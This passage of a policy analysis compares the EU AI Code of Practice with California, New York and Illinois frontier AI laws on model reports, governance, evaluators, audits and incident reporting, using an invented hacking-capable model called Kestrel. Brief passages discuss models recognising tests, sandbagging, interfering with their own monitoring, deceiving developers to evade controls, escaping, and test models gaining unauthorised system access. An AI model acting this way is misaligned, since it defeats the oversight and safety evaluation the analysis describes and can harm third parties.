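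The critics are right that the Code mostly lets each company decide where to set its tiers. One signatory could require stronger safeguards at a 40% success rate on business networks and another only at 80%, and both could explain their reasoning carefully. The AI Office is best placed to notice the difference because it receives every signatory's unredacted framework and can compare them.

It could use that comparison to move towards common tiers without a new law, starting with the four specified risks. The chairs recommended that the AI Office issue continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops, and the European Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years. The first review is due by July 2027, counting from publication.

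## Reports to regulators and the public

To compare companies' risk tiers, the AI Office has to know how each company applied its own tiers to a real model. It gets this information from the Model Report, which Commitment 7 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires for models with systemic risk. In California, New York and Illinois, companies publish the main documents on their websites, and officials receive little information about released models beyond what is public.

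### What a Model Report contains

The core of the report is the company's argument that the model's risks are acceptable. The company must justify this in detail, including its safety margins, and explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced that decision. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. For example, the developer of Kestrel, the invented model with the hacking tests, might write that its argument holds only while the hacking functions are restricted to vetted security firms. If the company later found criminals using a vetted firm's account, it would have clear reason to review the argument.

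The company must also submit all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. It must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it got the best performance out of the model, and, where the comparison makes sense, how the scores compare with people's. It must compare the model's risk at full ability with its risk once safeguards are in place. For Kestrel, the AI Office would see the 17 attacks that succeeded without safeguards and the two that succeeded with the final safeguards.

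The company must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score. Five may be too few to reveal scoring errors. Suppose Kestrel attacked each of the 40 business networks once, and the company scored four of the attempts wrongly. Five random samples would include at least one of those four only about 43% of the time, while 20 would do so about 95% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should whenever a result is close to a threshold. The company must also supply the record of any test run that materially affected its view of a risk, even if it was not among the random samples.

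The rest of the report covers:

- how the company built the model, what the model can do, and how people will use it, including in the development and oversight of other models;
- the principles the company wants the model to follow, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message);
- the safeguards and their limits, for example that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot;
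- protection against theft;
- available reports from outside evaluators, or the company's reasons for using none;
- developments that change the wider risk picture, such as a much more efficient design or written reasoning that people find harder to follow;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, how later versions may differ, and what new safeguards they will have.

The six-month plan is unusual because it gives a regulator information about products that don't exist yet. It must also cover the use of other AI models in the work. The Code's recitals treat such plans as subject to change, so a company can revise them without breaking a promise.

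Commitment 10 adds a file that the company must keep for at least ten years after the model's release and hand over on request. The file contains detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into products, its evaluations and its safeguards. The company must also keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods. If a model caused harm years after release, officials could still reconstruct why the company thought it was safe.

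### When the AI Office receives the report

The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. There is no waiting period, so officials may get a long technical document on the day customers start using the model. They will usually have seen the company's framework by then, but the test results may be new to them.

The results can also arrive after release. A company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead with the release and any changes to the wider risk picture, but it can leave out the evaluation results, the samples and the description of the safeguards.

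Letting companies submit the full report up to three weeks late is a reasonable concession for a closed model, because the company can restrict the model if officials find a mistake in the report. The delay is much harder to defend for an open-weight model, because people can copy the weights in far less than three weeks and the company can't recall the copies. The Code treats both kinds of model alike, though the AI Office could consider the difference when it judges whether a company acted in good faith.

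In the AI Office's copy of its report, a company may redact only what the national security laws that apply to it require. An American company that took part in the White House's classified tests may therefore have to leave out the results of those tests.

After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's argument. That could be one of the conditions it listed, a new use of the model, an incident or near miss, or a better test method that casts doubt on the old results. If the company's own change to the model triggers the update, as giving Kestrel new hacking tools might, the company must finish a new full assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. Once the update is confirmed, the company has five business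 days to give it to the AI Office.

For its most capable models on the market, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and circumstances haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk identified. The six-month requirement stops applying to an older model once the company has stronger ones, even if the older model still has far more users.

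### What the Code makes public

Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The signatory can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the measure doesn't require it to mark what it removed. The signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

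How much the public learns therefore depends on the meaning of "necessary". A company could argue that publication would add nothing because the AI Office already has the full report. An outside researcher could argue that independent scrutiny improves almost any risk assessment, which would make publication necessary in nearly every case. The exemption for similarly safe models gives the researcher some support, because the drafters would have had little need for it if they had expected publication to be rare. But the company decides first, and outsiders will find it hard to show that publication is necessary when they haven't seen the report.

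### Transparency reports in the United States

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. It also requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

A developer below the revenue threshold has to report little more than basic product information. Under the statute, in AGORA's copy, its report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on those uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card or model card, the document that AI companies usually publish with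 a new model.

New York's reports will have the same contents as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois follows the same list. The text of its bill that the Illinois General Assembly published before the governor signed it also requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare many reports at once.

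A company can use one set of documents for all three states. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law firm also notes that Illinois doesn't define a "substantial" modification. Neither do the other two states, but each requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company that updates its models every few weeks can therefore largely decide for itself which updates to report.

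Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, notes that companies often disclose their safety protocols in redacted form. The state laws require a company to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and to keep the full version for five years.

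SB 53 does not specify how detailed the summaries must be, so Kestrel's developer could comply by reporting that the model reached the first threshold and that restrictions then brought the risk within its limits, without mentioning the safety margin or the number of attempts.

### Reports to state officials

In California, large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, full or summarised assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). The public doesn't receive these reports. They are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. New York allows a different schedule only if its regulator agrees.

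These summaries matter most for a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, because they may be the only regular information about the model's risks that people outside the company receive. But the company writes the summaries itself, and SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand the assessments behind them.

Few people will read the summaries. California's office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The provision that lets the office pass incident reports to legislators and the federal government doesn't mention the summaries, and the office's yearly report, required from 2027, covers only incidents. New York's regulator may share the summaries with other government bodies, according to the New York State Senate's text of the act. Its own yearly report, from 2028, can include anything it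 considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. New York's lawmakers are therefore more likely than California's to hear about a worrying pattern inside the companies.

That regulator is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. It will also receive disclosure statements from large developers. A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded company must name only those who own at least 50%. A developer that lists its shares may therefore name no one. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed.

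New York can require more disclosure without a new law. MultiState notes that the office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, and the act's examples include making companies send the office their frameworks. If the office required unredacted copies, New York's rules would be much closer to the European arrangement.

The table leaves out incident reports, which go to officials under all four sets of rules.

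| Rules | What the regulator sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | Unredacted framework and Model Reports, apart from national security redactions; detailed technical file on request | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, if necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk |
| California | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions |
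| New York, from 2027 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; disclosure statement every two years | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions; list of companies that have filed statements |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; yearly disclosure statement | Transparency reports, with redactions; list of companies that have filed statements; from 2028, framework and results of yearly audits, with redactions |

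### Brussels and Sacramento compared

CPO Magazine ranks California's transparency rules above the EU's because California requires companies to publish their safety plans, while the EU only requires companies to submit them privately to regulators. It is right that only California guarantees the public access to these plans. But the EU's AI Office gets evaluation scores and samples, safety margins and plans that California officials don't routinely receive.

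The contrast is weaker for models that a company hasn't released. A Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, so the AI Office may know about an internal model only from the company's notification, its framework and the six-month plan in an earlier report. California's office should get information every few months about the risks of using such a model. It could therefore know more than the AI Office about the models that outsiders know least about, even if it gets only a summary.

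Many companies are subject to both the EU and California rules, and anyone can read the documents they publish for California. The AI Office can therefore compare a company's public account with its unredacted Model Report. If the public account were materially misleading about catastrophic risk, it would violate SB 53. But the Code puts Model Reports under Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects confidential information, and that may prevent the AI Office from alerting California's attorney general.

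### How much should stay confidential

Some secrecy protects the public. A full account of Kestrel's tests would show criminals which attacks still got past the safeguards, and publishing the test questions would spoil them for later use, as with the White House's benchmarks. A company is also more likely to make the admissions the Code asks for, such as doubts about its own estimate or ways its argument could fail, if competitors and opposing lawyers won't read them.

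The drawback is that scrutiny then depends entirely on the AI Office. If the office is short of staff or misses the statistical weakness in Kestrel's last test, nobody else can find it. The public also can't judge whether the regulator is being too lenient. California's legislature found that transparency can advance competition as well as accountability, since customers can prefer the more careful company and rivals can copy its methods.

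Publication doesn't achieve much by itself. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, but Americans for Responsible Innovation quote this line from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind SB 53: "Transparency alone is insufficient." Somebody has to be able to test what a company publishes, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

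The reasons for secrecy apply to some parts of a report much more than to others. Transcripts of successful attacks, details of the safeguards and plans for future models should stay with the regulator. Thresholds, scores, margins and the number of attempts are of little use to an attacker, and an outside statistician would need them to check the company's conclusion. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires companies to publish these figures. The AI Office could partly fix this by treating them as "necessary" under Measure 10.2, and New York's office could do the same by using its power to add publication rules.

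California's blanket exemption for the internal-use summaries is harder to justify. If a model escaped its developer's control before release, the people harmed might never have used the company's products or been able to read about the risk. The summaries may contain details worth protecting, but the state could publish an anonymised yearly overview of them, as it must already do for incidents.

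## Responsibility inside the company and checks from outside

Companies write the reports that regulators receive, so it matters who inside the company judges a model's risks and whether that person can object to a release. Commitment 8 of the Code's safety chapter deals with this. California, New York and Illinois ask large developers only to describe the internal governance that puts their frameworks into practice.

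### Who is responsible for what

In Measure 8.1, Samwald and colleagues divide the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities and describe one way of assigning them:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, which supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- Ownership belongs to the executives who run research and product development. They manage the risks that their own work creates and the response to serious incidents.
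- Support and monitoring belongs to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who helps the owners, watches how they handle the risks and conducts risk assessments.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the company's processes are adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

To avoid a conflict of interest, the executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for research, products or any other core business that may create systemic risk. Suppose the head of product at Kestrel's developer has promised customers a release in March, and the first round of safeguards fails its test in February. If the same person also decided whether the result was good enough, they would be judging a result that threatened their own deadline. The heads of research and product still own the risk because they make the decisions that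 create it, such as which tools a model can use. Banks divide responsibility for financial risk in much the same way.

A company that follows this whole arrangement, as far as it suits the risks of its models, is presumed to meet Measure 8.1. A company with a different structure can still comply, but it has to show that it divides responsibilities clearly and covers all four. Small companies can give oversight to a single board member. They also need at least one executive to support and monitor risk management, but the provision for them does not repeat the ban on combining this job with research or product work.

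The Code does not give the monitoring executive a veto. If a chief risk officer argued that Kestrel's risks were unacceptable and the chief executive disagreed, the company could still judge them acceptable and go ahead. The Model Report would have to describe how the company reached its decision, but the Code does not expressly require the report to mention the officer's objection. The AI Office could ask about any objection, since the company must keep track of its key decisions.

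Under Measure 8.2, the board must ensure that the people responsible for risk get enough staff, money, information and computation. Safety testers cannot run the tests that the Code requires without chips, and they need the same chips as the researchers training the next model.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which appeared in October, analyses all of Commitment 8 but concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It interprets the text by its wording, its context in EU law and its purpose, and compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends priorities for carrying out each of the three measures and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. It also draws on the EU law principles that a duty should be proportionate and effective in practice. These can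 conflict here, because proportionality favours letting a small company combine roles, while effectiveness favours separating them wherever one person would otherwise check their own work.

### Protection for whistleblowers

None of these arrangements helps much if everyone with authority wants a release and the only objector is a junior employee. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven example indicators. They include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, yearly reminders of the company's whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The retaliation example covers anyone who learned the information while working for the company, so it appears to include contractors.

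But these are only examples of indicators, so a signatory that dismissed a whistleblower would not clearly have broken a specific commitment. It would be showing a poor risk culture, though, and the AI Office could hold that against it.

EU law offers stronger protection. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and the Code leaves the rights under that directive intact. The directive protects current and former staff, contractors, trainees and job applicants. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online reporting tool that lets people send information anonymously and then exchange messages with officials. A researcher in San Francisco could also send a report, but the directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so it probably would not stop an American employer from dismissing that researcher.

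SB 53's rules are especially important because most of the largest developers are based in California. The law bars a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. If they show that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

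Critics object that late amendments narrowed this protection to covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition excludes an engineer who trains models and sees in the logs that one has been interfering with its own monitoring, unless the engineer's job includes managing such risks. It also excludes contractors who test models for the company, because they are not employees.

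The criticism is mostly right, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of the law. Those who see a danger that breaks no law remain unprotected, and there may be many such dangers under a statute that lets each company write its own safety rules.

Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee. Its whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year before its framework and audit duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to give anyone who uses the internal channel a monthly update on the investigation. The developer must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any accused in the report.

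The Illinois act does not list retaliation among the violations that lead to a civil penalty, and it creates no right for individuals to sue. An employee fired in retaliation would therefore have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves in force.

### Outside evaluators before release

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment in these jurisdictions require the company to share the result with a named authority. By contrast, the Code requires signatories to report their results and, in most cases, to let outsiders run their own tests.

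Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk as part of the full assessment before release, with two exceptions. A company needs no outside evaluators for a risk on which its model counts as similarly safe or safer. It can also proceed without them if it searched early (for example, with a public call open for 20 business days), promptly notified the evaluators it identified, and still could not appoint anyone qualified.

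A company that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For Kestrel, that could mean a safety margin wider than ten percentage points. The company must also justify the exception in its Model Report. This matters because a company could set terms that nobody would accept, such as a low fee or an impossible deadline. The AI Office would have to judge whether the search was genuine.

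Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and good information security. They must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. They must also be free of any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. The Code does not forbid the company from paying them, but they could become dependent if it provides too much of their income. An evaluator is probably still independent if a twentieth of its income comes from one developer, but probably not if half does.

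The company must give evaluators the same kind of access, information and time as its own testers. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy the requirement by giving a respected laboratory brief access to the public version. The Model Report must describe the access evaluators received, or the evaluators can describe it to the AI Office directly. The company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

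The company, not the evaluators, decides whether to release a model. It can disagree with them, but it has to report whether and how their input influenced its decision. For example, if outside testers broke into 12 of the 40 business networks in Kestrel's final test and the company's own team broke into two, the company would have to explain to the AI Office why it trusted its own figure.

California and New York do not require outside testing, so a large developer could truthfully state in its transparency report that no outside evaluators were involved.

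### Free access after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both where available. The signatory can provide this access remotely, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies. As before release, similarly safe or safer models are exempt.

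Access to the least protected version is valuable because refusals hide abilities. If the public version of Kestrel refuses to attack a network, an outsider learns that the refusal worked on that attempt, but not what the model could do if someone removed its training to refuse. The company must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators, and it can set stricter criteria and security rules for the least protected version than for the public one. It also decides who meets the criteria, so it could favour friendly applicants.

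Researchers who test commercial products have reason to fear lawsuits and blocked accounts. A signatory therefore promises not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators over their tests or publications, as long as they:

- do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- do not deliberately misuse users' confidential data, and delete any they come across as soon as the law allows;
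- do not deliberately use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses.

Under that procedure, the company may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, after learning of the findings. It may extend the delay only if exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. If an evaluator found that anyone could pass the checks that restrict Kestrel's hacking functions to vetted security firms, six weeks should be enough to tighten those checks. A weakness in the model itself could take much longer to fix, and the company could then argue for an extension.

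This protection is one company's promise, so it does not bind prosecutors or third parties whose systems the tests affect. It covers only evaluators the company has admitted, so Measure 3.5 does not protect a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw through an ordinary paid account.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit has "no analog in California or New York law".

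Lawmakers in California and New York both considered requiring audits. A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required them yearly from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. New York's RAISE Act also originally required a yearly audit, but the amended act does not. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a significant change from self-reported compliance and compares it with the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms.

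The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence. Levi and colleagues summarise this competence as including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but the statute's wording is a little looser. It requires experience "employing or contracting with" people who have that expertise, so an accounting firm with no AI specialists on its permanent staff could qualify if it had hired suitable consultants before.

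Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result of the audit. The auditor is entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for an auditor to compare a safety framework with hundreds of pages of test records.

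The act requires the audit to cover compliance with one section, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks and misleading statements. Auditors do not have to check compliance with the duties to report incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Some law firms describe the scope differently. Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly, as compliance with the act's obligations, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it more narrowly, as compliance with the framework requirements.

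The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material departures from the requirements, and give any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has appointed senior people to be responsible for compliance and given them real power. This is the closest any of the state laws comes to the Code's Commitment 8. The lead auditor signs the report, which also lists the staff involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used.

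Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact it on the same grounds as its public documents. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

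The first audits in Illinois may not reveal much, because the duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor. An auditor working early in 2028 would have only a few weeks of compliance to examine. Companies that already follow a framework in California will have longer records, which an auditor could use as evidence of how well their controls work.

### Auditing compliance and testing safety

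The audit required by the Illinois law checks whether a company obeyed the law and followed its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to test a model, although the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that the law enables "independent inspections of AI systems". Evaluations under the Code, by contrast, assess how dangerous a model is.

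Kestrel's last test met the 10% limit in its developer's framework, so an Illinois auditor would correctly find that the company had complied. The small sample would not violate the framework unless the framework promised a larger one. An evaluator who ran the attacks on 200 networks might still find that the safeguards failed 15% of the time.

Conversely, a company might release a harmless model without the board approval that its framework requires. An evaluator would find nothing wrong with the model, but an auditor would find a breach. The breach would matter because the company may also skip approval for a dangerous model.

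| | Evaluation before release, under the Code | Access after release, under the Code | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How dangerous is the model? | What did the earlier tests miss? | Did the company follow the law and its framework? |
| Who does the work | Evaluators the company appoints | Evaluators who meet the company's published criteria | An auditor the company hires |
| Timing | During the full assessment | While the model is on the market | Every year from 2028 |
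| Who learns the result | AI Office, through the Model Report | The public, if the evaluator publishes | The public and state officials, with redactions |

An audit is therefore only as demanding as the company's own framework. A company that publishes its stricter EU framework in Illinois will face a much harder audit than a competitor with a vague framework, even if the competitor's models are more dangerous.

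### Weaknesses of outside checks

Few people outside the AI companies have the skills for this work, and the Code makes an exception for companies that may be unable to find any. Governments have begun to pay attention to the profession. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported in June that the UK had launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing. The shortage should be less severe for the Illinois audit than for technical evaluations, because few companies qualify as large frontier developers and checking records requires less specialised knowledge than testing whether a model can help design a virus.

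A deeper problem is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but a company can still switch auditors the following year. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the contract, which is a serious loss when there are so few potential clients. Financial auditing has the same weakness. After a series of accounting scandals, the United States created a public body in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The Illinois act sets up no equivalent and does not require companies to change auditors periodically.

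The state could reduce the conflict by choosing the auditors itself and charging the companies for them. It already has a way to collect the money, since large developers must pay their share of the cost of administering the act. The Code guarantees evaluators free access after release, which avoids having the company pay them. But evaluators must then find their own funding, so the models that get the most scrutiny may be those that interest a charity or a university.

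Even a well-funded, independent evaluator can get misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested. Samwald and colleagues list this ability among the possible sources of systemic risk. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is weaker evidence of how it will behave when it believes its actions have real consequences.

Tests of ability are less affected when a model recognises that it is being tested, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can do so either way. The risk in these tests is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which Appendix 3.2 requires testers to minimise with state-of-the-art techniques. Access to a model's written reasoning and internal calculations helps, since either may reveal that the model has noticed the test. Monitoring real use after release also helps, although harm may already have begun by then. A compliance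 audit does not solve the problem, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran every test it promised even if the model recognised all of them as tests.

Evaluation results are also hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they evaluate biological risks. It adds that evaluations have mostly focused on ordinary public versions and less consistently covered trusted access programmes, which may give selected users a model with a different risk profile. Kestrel's vetted security firms are an example of such users in the cyber field.

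Some of this variation comes from decisions that do not look like findings. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling companies how to make them. This would require few resources and would help an outside evaluator see where a company had stopped testing, though it would not by itself show that the company had stopped too early.

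Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, according to Martino Lena. The European AI Office, which can already evaluate models itself, has invited people to register for a workshop on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk. Officials based in a laboratory would not depend on the company for their next contract, and they could observe a model during ordinary work, when there are fewer cues that it is being tested. But they would need years of access to be useful, and over that time inspectors can come to share the point of view of the people they inspect.

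## Reporting serious incidents

Evaluators and auditors can miss a danger, so the EU and the three US states also require companies to report serious incidents to officials. The rules differ most in which incidents companies must report. The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, while the state laws exclude almost all such breaches. That difference mattered in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems.

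### Serious incidents in EU law

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its result. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
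- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Indirect causes count, so a company may owe a report when the damage comes from another firm's product built on its model.

The Act gives no number of days. Commitment 9 in the European Commission's text of the Code supplies them:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
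|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The second row has no counterpart in the Act's definition, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading. A company could therefore argue that it must report a break-in only if the break-in also causes one of the harms on the Act's list. The second row would still matter under that reading, because it would shorten the deadline for some reports from 15 days to five. The argument against that reading is that the Code aims to limit systemic risk, and a model that breaks into other people's computers is relevant to that aim whether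 or not it damages anything.

Companies do not have to file separate reports on near misses, situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The AI Office may still hear about them, because reports on serious incidents must include any related patterns the company has noticed, and these can include data on near misses. A company may also have to reassess its safety framework after a near miss.

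### When the Code's clock starts

Each deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be long after the incident. The company must report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm, even without proof. The deadlines appear to be in calendar days, because the Code specifies business days elsewhere.

Suppose criminals use Kestrel to attack a hospital on 1 March, and the police tell its developer on 10 March. The developer must report the attack as a cybersecurity breach by 15 March. If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure and the disruption was serious and irreversible, the deadline is 12 March. If the developer learns on 20 March that a patient died, it can add the death to its next update.

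The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the material that shows its involvement. It also covers the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can leave the analysis of root causes for later and can mark information as not yet known. While the incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved when the company has repaired the harm where possible and has taken measures to assess and reduce the systemic risk.

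A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. The Code deals with this partly by requiring signatories to look for them in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also make it easier for customers and others to report problems, for instance by telling them about any direct reporting channels. One of the Code's recitals notes that relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, which is a reason to keep good records beforehand. The same recital states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies less reason to hide one.

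### Critical safety incidents in the US states

California's term is "critical safety incident". SB 53 limits it to four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
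- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

The first three require actual harm, so only deception can trigger a report before anyone is hurt. The second applies only to risks above the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

In California, a frontier developer of any size must report a serious incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Members of the public can also use the reporting system (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). The form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The state does not require an analysis of causes or regular updates, but a developer that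 learns more may amend its report.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not clearly apply to a model that has escaped and may hurt someone tomorrow, unless the model also deceived its developer. This is odd for an emergency rule, because a warning is most useful before anyone is hurt.

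New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, a fifth of California's normal limit. Both acts follow California's model, so the main change is in speed. For some events they are also faster than the Code:

| Event | The Code | California | New York and Illinois, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after a developer loses control of its model | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Death after criminals misuse a model | 10 days | No report, unless a catastrophic risk has materialised | As in California |
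| Cyberattack by a model, with nobody hurt | 5 days | No report, unless a catastrophic risk has materialised | As in California |
| Model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, no harm yet | No set deadline | 15 days, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | 72 hours, on the same condition |

California's rules would therefore not require anyone to report the attack on the hospital, even after the patient's death. The criminals were directing Kestrel, so nobody had lost control of it, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

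The last row is the only one where the state laws cover more than the Code. Deceiving a developer's monitors is not among the harms on the EU's list, although a signatory might have to update its Model Report if a model did this.

### Federal reports in place of state ones

SB 53 is meant to spare developers from having to report the same incident separately to the federal government and California. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and to the extent that it does, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules.

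The federal standard does not have to require companies to send any incident reports to California. The state could therefore stop receiving reports directly from companies that choose to follow the federal standard, and would depend on federal officials to pass the information on.

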